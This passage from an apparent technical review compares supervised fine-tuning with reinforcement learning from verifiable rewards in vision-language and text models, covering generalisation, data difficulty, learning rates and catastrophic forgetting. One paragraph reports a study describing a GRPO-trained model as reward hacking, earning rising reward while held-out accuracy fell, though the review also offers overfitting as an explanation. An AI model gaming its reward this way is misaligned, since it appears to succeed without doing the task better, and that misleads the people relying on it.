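Other evidence on vision gives partial support. *RL Makes MLLMs See Better than SFT* compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and uses neither rollouts nor automatic checks. In one configuration, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 points on questions about charts and documents, but by only about 0.3 points on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. The vision encoder alone also classified photographs up to two points more accurately after DPO. Both methods used the same images, questions and preferred answers, but DPO also used the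 rejected answers. The result suggests that learning from bad answers can improve a model's vision, but the comparison did not test RLVR.

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) is closer to the original experiment. It trained VLMs with GRPO in four game and navigation environments, and in all four this improved accuracy on questions about the images more than SFT did. The paper attributes the larger gains to better attention rather than better perception.

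### RLVR needed an SFT stage first

When Chu and colleagues applied RLVR to Llama without the initial SFT, every run on the text card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker couldn't extract a formula, so it received no useful reward. A short SFT stage fixed the output format, so the last column of the table above shows SFT followed by RLVR. DeepSeek had successfully trained a text model without SFT, and Chu and colleagues attributed the difference to the starting model.

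Too much SFT, by contrast, left a navigation model that RLVR couldn't correct. The model's accuracy under the new rule had already fallen below 1% before RLVR began, and it kept following the training rule afterwards. RLVR seems to have needed a model that could still sometimes follow the new instruction.

### The effect of a fixed prompt

Every card prompt in the SFT data said that face cards count as 10, so the model could learn to ignore that sentence without doing worse in training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that this caused the collapse. They worked with two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose four moves have different names in the test.

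To check the explanation, they built fake environments in which the prompt stated a new rule but the scorer still applied the old one. After SFT on bare answers, Llama solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when face cards counted as 5. It solved 68% in the fake environment, so it was still applying the old rule competently. The explanation fits Sokoban just as well, but it fits Qwen's card results less well, since Qwen solved 23% of hands when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% in the fake environment.

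They then varied the rule during training. The card prompts gave face cards many different values, and the Sokoban prompts replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words. They separately tested SFT on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows the share of hands solved in the card game. The last column for each model gives results on the rule that Chu and colleagues used as their test.

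| Training | Qwen, face cards 5 | Qwen, 11 to 13 | Llama, face cards 5 | Llama, 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers, one rule | 23% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT, answers, varied rules | 71% | 7% | 64% | 6% |
| SFT, reasoning, one rule | 90% | 86% | 91% | 86% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied rules | 93% | 89% | 93% | 89% |
| RLVR after brief SFT | 80% | 80% | 87% | 76% |

Models trained on varied prompts learned to read the rule, but their scores on the original test hardly improved. That test also requires arithmetic with numbers that never appear in training, and worked reasoning accounted for nearly all of the improvement on it. Varied prompts mattered more in Sokoban. When the test replaced the moves with arbitrary symbols, Qwen scored 0% after SFT on ordinary answers, 84% with varied prompts alone, 22% with worked reasoning alone and 100% with both.

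This weakens the claim that SFT itself is to blame, because every SFT row used the same loss. It doesn't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the reasoning used for SFT came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same games. They kept only its correct answers. They also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average over the tests, including those with new rules. This favours any method whose performance peaks and then collapses, as SFT on bare answers did when they repeated the original experiment.

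A theoretical result supports the same conclusion for bare answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses models that learn to find paths through a network from example paths. It finds that SFT stores how often each next step occurs with a given position and destination. A model trained this way can't combine two familiar stretches into a new route.

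### Both methods on the same visual questions

Better data also changed the result for VLMs. Yu and colleagues took both their SFT examples and about 30,000 questions for RLVR from one collection of visual reasoning datasets. The previous section gave some of their results for SFT. The full comparison, averaged over four visual maths benchmarks, includes *DAPO*'s variant of GRPO:

| Starting model | Start | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
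|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO by about two points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 on the strongest. SFT clearly beat DAPO only on the two weakest. Besides the shortage of correct rollouts in weak models, the choice of teachers may help explain this. The weaker students had more to learn from the Qwen2.5-VL teachers, one of which was the same model as the strongest student.

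The amount of data also mattered. SFT did better than GRPO with 1,000 to 5,000 examples, and SFT with 2,000 examples matched GRPO with 20,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined slightly. The comparison isn't quite equal, because each SFT example contains a full solution and each GRPO example only a final answer to check against. It is still relevant to a developer who has a good teacher model and few questions.

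Yu and colleagues then tested whether training on visual maths carried over to other tasks. On general visual benchmarks, the methods usually scored within two points of each other. SFT tended to do better on open-ended questions, and RLVR on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. On three text-only benchmarks covering maths, science and general knowledge, SFT slightly outperformed GRPO. Running SFT before GRPO matched or exceeded SFT alone. These results do not fit a general rule that only reinforcement learning transfers.

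They also found what they call deceptive rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, the reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out maths benchmarks rose, levelled off and then fell. Yu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task better. However, overfitting to a small set of questions would produce the same curves, and the rewards were simple checks of the answer and its format. Either way, RLVR can make a model better on its training questions but worse on new ones. Running SFT first reduced the problem, giving lower training rewards but better test scores.

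### Are hard examples to blame?

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) accept that RLVR usually generalises better but attribute this to the examples each method learns from. GRPO in effect skips questions whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, so it trains mainly on questions of medium difficulty, whereas SFT trains on every example, including those far beyond the model's current ability.

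They tested this on two tasks: naming the object in a photograph and drawing a box around the object that a phrase describes. The starting model answered each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal numbers of each.

Training on hard photographs raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 78.3% to 85.3%, but lowered its accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects from 57.3% to 43.3%. Training on medium-difficulty photographs produced the same gain on ordinary photographs and slightly raised accuracy on artistic images, to 58.7%. Training on easy photographs did no harm but improved the model little.

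The remedy, difficulty-curated SFT, removes the hard examples before training. One version keeps only medium examples, as GRPO in effect does, and another keeps the easy ones too. The table gives the average over four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task. The averages for the starting models are calculated from the individual scores in the paper.

| Model | Start | SFT, all data | GRPO | SFT, medium only | SFT, easy and medium |
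|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.7 | 56.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but its four scores average 61.1.)

Filtered SFT did best on both models. On the larger one, it was also three to five times faster than GRPO, even counting the time spent sorting the data. However, its accuracy was about two points lower than that of unfiltered SFT on the photographs most like the training set. GRPO raised the out-of-distribution average only about half a point above its starting score, so it led ordinary SFT mostly because ordinary SFT lowered that average.

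Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full photograph set, but a share of just 5% was enough to lower accuracy on artistic images by 3.7 points compared with having none. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients throughout training, which fits the form of the SFT loss.

The filter doesn't always explain the whole gap. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When Lu and colleagues instead updated every parameter of the smaller model, GRPO beat ordinary SFT by 15.6 points on artistic images, and filtering recovered 10.0 of those points. For the larger model, filtering recovered all of the difference.

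It is also unclear whether difficulty is the cause. Medium questions are defined as those the model sometimes answers correctly, so for short answers such as object names, the filter selects reference answers that the model already produces. The benefit could come from training on familiar answers, and hard examples may also include more wrong or ambiguous labels. Comparing hard questions that have human-verified labels with hard questions that have unverified labels would help to separate these explanations.

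The method did transfer to longer answers. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, with solutions written by the larger model GLM-4.5, medium-only SFT averaged 55.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.9% for ordinary SFT and 53.1% for GRPO.

### How much of the slogan survives?

"SFT memorizes" is a good description of long training on bare answers under one fixed rule. Other researchers have reproduced this failure to generalise and largely explained it. The claim is not true of the SFT loss in general, because the same loss gives good out-of-distribution results when the training examples are better.

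Larger experiments on text models support this. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that the original experiment didn't train on long reasoning. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-14B long solutions to Countdown, a target-number game that closely resembles the card game. Its score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. Long solutions to varied maths problems helped more, raising the science score to 63.3%, but only after several passes through the data. After one pass, results outside maths had barely improved or had fallen, so a short experiment would have given the false impression that SFT doesn't generalise. Weaker models gained little and tended just to write longer answers, which resembles the pseudo reasoning reported in VLMs.

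The strength of the starting model matters for VLMs too. In *VisGym* (2026), a set of interactive visual tasks, researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B identical SFT. On harder versions of the tasks, the newer model succeeded nearly twice as often. Some of the original result may therefore be specific to the Llama model of the time.

RL generalises better than SFT in most of these comparisons, but its advantage ranges from half a point to 61 points, and it can fail to generalise when rewards are deceptive. Part of the advantage may come from the number of answers RLVR trains on. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a text model on maths and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RLVR raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per question did worse. SFT matched RLVR when it was given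 as many solutions as RLVR had sampled, about 138,000 including wrong ones. A mixture of 90% solutions from the RLVR-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still.

That mixture, like the best card-game data, requires someone to have run reinforcement learning first. The averages also partly reflect whether a model's answers are in the format the scorer expects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because the scorer couldn't parse most of its answers.

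The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that unfavourable training conditions may explain poor generalisation after SFT better than an inherent limit does. The evidence is less complete for VLMs. Lin, Sang and colleagues gave their models the cards as text, so training on varied rules and worked reasoning still needs to be tested on the visual card game, where models trained with SFT had trouble learning even the original rule.

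## How much does a model forget under each method?

Researchers measured forgetting in VLMs before RLVR became a common way to train them. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of LLaVA, an early open VLM, on four image-classification datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They froze the vision encoder and trained either the projector alone or the projector together with LoRA parameters in the language model. They looked for hallucinations, meaning answers the image doesn't support. They used only supervised training, so their experiments couldn't show whether another method would have caused less forgetting.

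Two later groups trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL with both methods, one on a single task that the model couldn't do at all and the other on seven tasks in turn.

### A puzzle the models could not solve

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, chose jigsaw puzzles because they wanted a task that pre-training had not covered. They cut a photograph into a 3×3 grid, shuffled the nine pieces and asked the model which of the 362,880 possible orders restores the picture, written as a list of the digits 0 to 8. GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved none of the test puzzles and placed about one piece in nine correctly, no better than guessing. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers later trained, also solved none before that training.

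They made about 22,000 training puzzles and tried three kinds of training. The first was GRPO with four rollouts per puzzle. Its reward combined a format check, the share of pieces in the right place and a bonus for a complete solution. The partial credit mattered because early rollouts almost never solved a whole puzzle. Even with partial credit, the model solved fewer than 5% of puzzles throughout its first pass over the data.

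The second was SFT on the answers alone, and the third was SFT on answers with reasoning from GPT-4o. GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzles, so the researchers gave it each solution and had it write reasoning to match.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent apart from the training steps.

| | Start | RLVR | SFT, bare answers | SFT, GPT-4o reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
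| Training steps | – | 27,360 | 400 | 4,100 |
| Jigsaw puzzles solved | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 |
| Questions on documents (DocVQA) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 83.4 | 83.4 | 51.7 | 80.5 |
| General visual questions (MMStar) | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| Whether an object is present (POPE) | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 |
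| College-level problems (MMMU) | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 |

With only 100 test puzzles, the differences between 75, 78 and 80 could easily be chance. All three versions learned the puzzle about equally well, so the RLVR model didn't keep its old abilities simply by learning less. It lost at most 1.3 points on any test of those abilities. The model trained with SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning lost 37.5 points at finding objects but only 2 to 5 points on most of the other tests. An object-finding answer is a box, written as a list of numbers much like a jigsaw solution, and Zhang and colleagues found the heaviest losses on tasks whose answers resembled the puzzle's.

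Training on bare answers did far more harm, but some of those scores are too low to reflect lost knowledge alone. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right, and guessing on a multiple-choice test like MMStar should score above zero. The model had probably stopped answering in a form the scorer could read.

The 3-billion-parameter model had a different pattern of losses. SFT on bare answers cut its object-finding score from 88.8% to 6.1% but lowered its POPE score by only a point. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning cut object finding less, to 74.2%, but lowered POPE from 86.9% to 69.4%. Which kind of SFT caused more forgetting therefore depends on the benchmark. With RLVR, the model lost no more than 2.1 points on any test scored in per cent.

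The order was the same for text-only Qwen2.5 models trained on hard maths problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the score on the new problems from 32.1% to 49.3% and left the score on school maths (GSM8K) at 90%. SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning reached 45.0% on the new problems but lowered GSM8K to 85.8% and the score on an instruction-following test from 80.6% to 64.4%. SFT on answers alone did not improve the score on the new problems (30.3%) and lowered GSM8K to 21.8%.

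The model trained with RLVR forgot little but needed much more training than the SFT models. The gap is smaller in puzzles than in steps, because each RLVR step used four puzzles and each SFT step used sixteen. Counting repeats, RLVR went through about 109,000 puzzles, compared with 66,000 for SFT with reasoning and 6,400 for SFT on bare answers. RLVR also generated four rollouts for every puzzle, or nearly 440,000 in all.

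### Seven tasks in a row

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven tasks in sequence, without going back to earlier datasets. The tasks covered, in order, school science (ScienceQA), text in photographs (TextVQA), pictures taken by blind people (VizWiz), objects and their relations (GQA), geometry problems (Geometry3K), pathology images (PathVQA) and computer-generated scenes (Super-CLEVR). Besides GRPO, they tested two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, and ReMax compares a single rollout's reward with that of the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token.

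The next table shows accuracy after the whole sequence of tasks. For comparison, one column gives the accuracy of a model trained with SFT on all seven tasks at once, which researchers usually treat as the upper bound for sequential training.

| Task | Start | SFT | GRPO | ReMax | SFT, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.5 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 |
| TextVQA | 62.8 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 71.4 | 69.9 |
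| VizWiz | 45.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| GQA | 47.2 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| PathVQA | 21.8 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 33.3 | 61.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 41.1 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Average | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 61.5 |
| Forgetting measure | – | −10.4 | −2.3 | −3.8 | – |

(The paper prints 62.9 as the average for the last column, but its seven scores average 61.5.)

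GRPO's final scores were higher than SFT's on the first five tasks and lower on the last two. Forgetting explains part of this pattern, because the last tasks were followed by the least further training. On ScienceQA, the first task, SFT's score fell from 95.2% to 76.1% during later training, while GRPO's fell from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0%.

GRPO also learned less on some tasks. Forgetting can explain very little of its 21-point deficit on PathVQA, because only one task came afterwards. The starting model may rarely have produced correct answers about pathology for GRPO to reinforce. A developer who needed only pathology answers would have been better off with SFT.

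A model that forgets less isn't always more accurate on average. ReMax's forgetting measure was much closer to zero than SFT's, but its average accuracy was no higher, mainly because it did worse on PathVQA.

The forgetting measure counts only what a model loses after it has trained on a task, so it misses any harm done by that training. This matters on Geometry3K, where SFT left the model 17.5 points below its starting accuracy. The model trained on all the tasks at once did just as poorly, so later tasks can't be the main cause of the drop. The model may have stopped working through problems before answering, since GRPO without written reasoning also ended at only 23.8%.

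To measure general ability, the researchers used MMMU and POPE again and added MMLU-Pro, a hard text-only test of academic knowledge. For these tests, they prompted the model to reason before answering.

| Test | Start | SFT | SFT, all at once | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 35.4 |
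| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 85.2 |

GRPO slightly improved all three scores, but ReMax, another reinforcement learning method, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro. SFT on all the tasks at once lost slightly more (14.3 points), which means that the damage to general knowledge doesn't depend on learning tasks in sequence.

SFT lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score partly by making its reasoning less useful. Asking the starting model to reason first raised its score from 40.0 to 47.5. After SFT, the same request made almost no difference, with scores of 30.1 and 30.6. But even without reasoning, the SFT model scored about ten points lower than the starting model, so the loss of useful reasoning doesn't explain the whole drop.

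Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with other models. The forgetting measure was −4.4 for SFT and −0.4 for GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and −7.1 for SFT and −0.2 for GRPO on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Reversing the order of the tasks barely changed GRPO's figures. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into later training, a standard remedy, improved SFT's figure on the smaller model only from −4.4 to −2.8.

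They also trained a text model on school maths and then on medical exam questions, and got −10.4 for SFT and −1.8 for GRPO. When there are two tasks, this measure halves the loss on the first, so the model lost about 21 points in maths with SFT and fewer than four with GRPO.

### Was supervised fine-tuning too aggressive?

In both experiments, SFT ran at a much higher learning rate than RLVR. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the model's parameters:

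$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta).$$

Both groups used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RLVR. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 16 examples for SFT and 4 for RLVR, while Lai and colleagues used batches of 24 for SFT and collected rollouts on 512 questions at a time for RLVR. Any difference in forgetting could therefore come from the method, the learning rate or the batch size.

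A useful test is whether a model can learn the new task just as well through SFT with gentler settings, and how much it then forgets. Using the same learning rate for both methods wouldn't settle the question, because their losses produce gradients of different sizes.

In *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into multiple-choice questions about the class of each image, with plausible wrong options. They trained the model on these questions for one pass through the data, about 80,000 steps, and then tested it in two other ways. One test used the same question with different kinds of image, such as flowers and cars. The other used new questions and new images, from MMMU and a second general benchmark. Before training,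 the model answered 80.1% of the ImageNet questions correctly.

| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy | Change, same question on other images | Change, new questions and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all parameters | $10^{-5}$ | 91.6% | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, all parameters | $10^{-6}$ | 91.4% | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 91.1% | +0.5 | −3.0 |
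| Vision encoder, all parameters | $10^{-5}$ | 91.1% | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder, all parameters | $10^{-6}$ | 91.0% | −1.4 | +0.5 |

(The paper labels the fourth column as new questions on familiar images, but its other tables show that it holds the results for the familiar question on other images.)

Lowering the SFT learning rate from its value in the jigsaw and seven-task experiments to the value used for RLVR removed nearly all of the forgetting and lowered the new-task score by 0.2 points. This is strong evidence that a poor choice of learning rate can make SFT look much worse than it needs to.

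ImageNet was an easy case, since the model could already answer most of the questions. Li and colleagues therefore tried their gentler recipe on two unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy at identifying white blood cells under a microscope rose from 18.2%, close to chance, to 84.3%, and accuracy at recognising surgical instruments doubled to 51.3%. The general score, 61.8 before training, fell by less than a point in both cases. So SFT can teach a VLM something almost entirely new without much forgetting. But the blood-cell task required a single-letter answer, which was a familiar format, while the jigsaw puzzles required both a new skill and an unusual kind of answer.

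At low learning rates, the model still got worse in one case, when it had to answer a new kind of question about the kind of image it had trained on. On ImageWikiQA, whose questions about ImageNet pictures cover facts such as a species' habitat, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0% even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

Gentle SFT also limited forgetting across a sequence of tasks. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on satellite and aerial images, medicine, driving, science and finance in turn, without replaying old data. After the last task, the model scored 79.1% on the satellite and aerial images, the first subject. An ordinary LoRA baseline on the same benchmark ended at 26.8%, below the model's score of 32.3% before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues didn't test RLVR on this sequence, so the experiment doesn't show which method would have caused less forgetting.

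### Re-running the comparisons in text models

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited published text-model experiments in which SFT had caused heavy forgetting. One of these came from *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in both Llama and Qwen models. Joshi et al. took the case with the worst forgetting, in which Llama-3.1-8B is trained on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and reproduced the gap between SFT and GRPO. When they lowered SFT's learning rate and batch size, it matched GRPO on MMLU and lost essentially nothing on the other tests.

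They blame the usual way of choosing settings, which is to pick whatever scores best on the new task. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, two SFT settings differed by 1.0 point on the new task and by 9.3 points on older abilities. In chemistry, choosing by the new task alone added 2.2 points to a gain of 34.6 but cost another 7.1 points elsewhere. Their alternative is to choose the setting that maximises the sum of both changes:

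$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the average change on older tasks, which is negative if the model forgets. For chemistry, the gentler setting scores 34.6 − 1.4 = 33.2, and the setting with the best chemistry result scores 36.8 − 8.5 = 28.3.

Careful tuning didn't make SFT competitive on every task. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own rollouts, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the reference answer. With the average loss on older abilities limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on bar exam questions and self-distillation gained 18.5. The two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use under the same limit. Like RLVR, self-distillation uses on-policy data, but it has no automatic check. The bar exam result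 suggests that on-policy data can offer an advantage when the new task is hard to learn in small steps.

The jigsaw experiment suggests that the learning rate does not fully explain forgetting. At the same high learning rate, object-finding accuracy was 81.4% after SFT on solutions written by the RLVR-trained model and 52.5% after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. The two runs differed only in the text of the answers and the number of steps, which was somewhat smaller in the first.

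The total distance the parameters move also explains forgetting poorly. With the optimisers commonly used for this training, each step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a crude ceiling on how far it can move. For the larger jigsaw model, this ceiling is 0.004 for SFT on bare answers, 0.027 for RLVR and 0.041 for SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, yet SFT on bare answers caused the most forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measured parameter drift in their own runs and found no clear difference between settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and settings that didn't.

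### Varying the settings for both methods

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the two methods more directly by comparing them at several learning rates and training lengths. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with SFT and with GRPO on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the datasets from the 2023 experiments on LLaVA. With SFT, high learning rates improved accuracy on the new images but caused catastrophic forgetting in other domains. The model forgot very little with GRPO at any setting.

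This agrees with the finding that SFT's forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate, but it also supports a narrower claim for RLVR. GRPO's advantage here was that it kept old abilities without carefully chosen settings. This matters in practice because developers can only tune settings to prevent the forgetting they think to measure. However, the CIFAR task is to name common objects and animals, many of which a modern VLM already recognises. Forgetting is easier to avoid when a model needs to change little to learn a task, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

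The researchers then tested whether forgetting reflects damage inside the vision encoder. They fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2-VL, on a spatial reasoning task with each method, then took out the encoders and retrained them. The SFT model's encoder still performed worse than the original, while the GRPO model's encoder did about as well as the original. If SFT had changed only how the model answers, its encoder should have matched the original too. Some of the harm therefore lay in how the model represented images, and this retraining didn't fully undo it.

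The probe used a different model and task from the CIFAR runs, so it doesn't establish how much of the forgetting in those runs came from the encoder. The ImageNet results suggest that the learning rate also affects forgetting. Training only the encoder lowered scores on other kinds of image by 9.9 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and by 1.4 points at $10^{-6}$. Both settings had little effect on general questions, where training the language model caused the largest drops.

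### Robots that learn by trial and error

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found an even larger difference between the methods in robot control. They studied vision-language-action models, which are VLMs adapted to output a robot's movements instead of text. In a simulator, they used GRPO with LoRA to train the model on a series of object-handling tasks, one at a time. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and they added no special protection against forgetting.

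The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time. The forgetting column below shows the average drop in success on earlier tasks, so a higher number is worse.

| Training | Final success on the training tasks | Forgetting | Success on tasks outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| SFT instead of GRPO | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
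| GRPO with a much smaller model | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

The SFT model lost 78.7 points on average, so it must have learned the earlier tasks well enough to succeed at least 78.7% of the time before forgetting them. It also lost nearly all of its ability on tasks outside the training set, where the starting model had succeeded 51.5% of the time. This is the most severe forgetting in any of these comparisons. However, Hu and colleagues report only one SFT configuration, and the ImageNet experiments show how much the results can depend on the configuration.

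The small model's forgetting score of 11.4 is low mainly because it learned so little from each task. Its success rate on the training tasks fell from about 67% before training to 13%.

GRPO without LoRA also failed badly, so reinforcement learning was not enough on its own. The number of trainable parameters doesn't seem to fully explain why LoRA forgets less. Raising LoRA's rank, which controls how complex its changes can be, from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only from 0.3 to 0.6. Full training changed the weights, by one standard measure of total size, about ten times as much as LoRA did at either rank. The learning rate may have contributed again, because a rate that suits LoRA can be much too high for full training. In the ImageNet experiments, LoRA at $10^{-4}$ forgot about as little as full training at $10^{-6}$.

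Lai and colleagues updated every parameter with GRPO, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and saw little forgetting over their seven tasks. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) both report that GRPO led to substantial forgetting on other sequences of image tasks.

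## Are the lost abilities erased or only hidden?

A model's score on a benchmark can fall for three reasons. Suppose a model answered a multiple-choice question about a picture of a heron correctly before fine-tuning, but is marked wrong afterwards. The model may have lost the ability to recognise herons. It may still recognise them but answer in the wrong form, such as "There is 1 bird in this image" when the question asked for a letter. Or it may give the right answer in a way the grading program misreads, such as "B, because the neck is too long for C", if the program takes the last letter it finds. All three are a problem for a user who needs a letter, but a developer can correct a bad answer format much more easily than missing knowledge.

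Both kinds of format problem probably affected the model trained on bare answers to jigsaw puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found that it often answered object-finding questions with a plain list of numbers instead of the expected structured record with a box and a label. A more tolerant grader could have accepted the numbers if they were the right coordinates, but not if they were a jigsaw solution, even though the model might still have been able to locate the object. Its score of 0.0 on MMStar, well below chance, also suggests a format problem.

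In another run, half the training answers were bare and half included GPT-4o's reasoning. This raised the MMStar score from 0.0% to 55.7%, but object-finding accuracy was 26.5%, even lower than the 32.9% after training on bare answers alone. Every training answer still ended in a list of digits, so format could again partly explain the low object-finding score.

*SEFE* (2025) distinguishes superficial forgetting, where the model answers in the wrong style, from essential forgetting, where the format is right but the content is wrong. It attributes superficial forgetting mainly to training on a single question format per task. An earlier paper, *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), described mild forgetting in a VLM's captions. After training on captions that mention visible text, the model tended to describe objects as having words on them when they had none.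 After training on a dataset with short answers, its captions became shorter. The captions were otherwise roughly correct.

### Losses that came back

The best evidence for hidden abilities in VLMs comes from the five-skill experiments by Zhu and colleagues. They trained models on 107,910 examples in five stages: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. No stage reused examples from an earlier one. After each stage, they tested the models on their eight held-out benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

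| Model and part trained | Start | Birds | Counting | Pathology | Text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, whole model | 76.4 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, whole language model | 77.9 | 59.5 | 13.1 | 45.1 | 67.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MLP layers only | 77.9 | 74.3 | 7.4 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 66.9 |

Training on counting caused a large drop each time, and training on pathology then reversed much of it. In the last row, the average fell from 74.3 to 7.4 and returned to 74.0. The score on chart questions rose from 0.0% to 74.2% during the pathology stage. Pathology images teach a model very little about charts, so the ability to read charts must have survived the counting stage.

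Bird identification followed the same pattern when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL's whole language model. Accuracy was 93.8% after the bird stage, 0.0% after counting, 64.4% after pathology and 91.5% after clocks. Each question offered 32 species, so guessing would have scored about 3%. No later stage taught the model to identify birds. The model's MMStar score also fell to 0.0% after counting, matching the jigsaw-trained model's, then recovered to 33.9% after pathology and 52.4% after the text stage.

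A high learning rate probably made the collapse in Qwen2.5-VL worse. The rate was $2\times10^{-5}$, four times the rate for LLaVA-OneVision and twice the rate in the jigsaw experiment. Even counting fell from 55.8% to 47.0% after the counting stage when the whole language model was trained.

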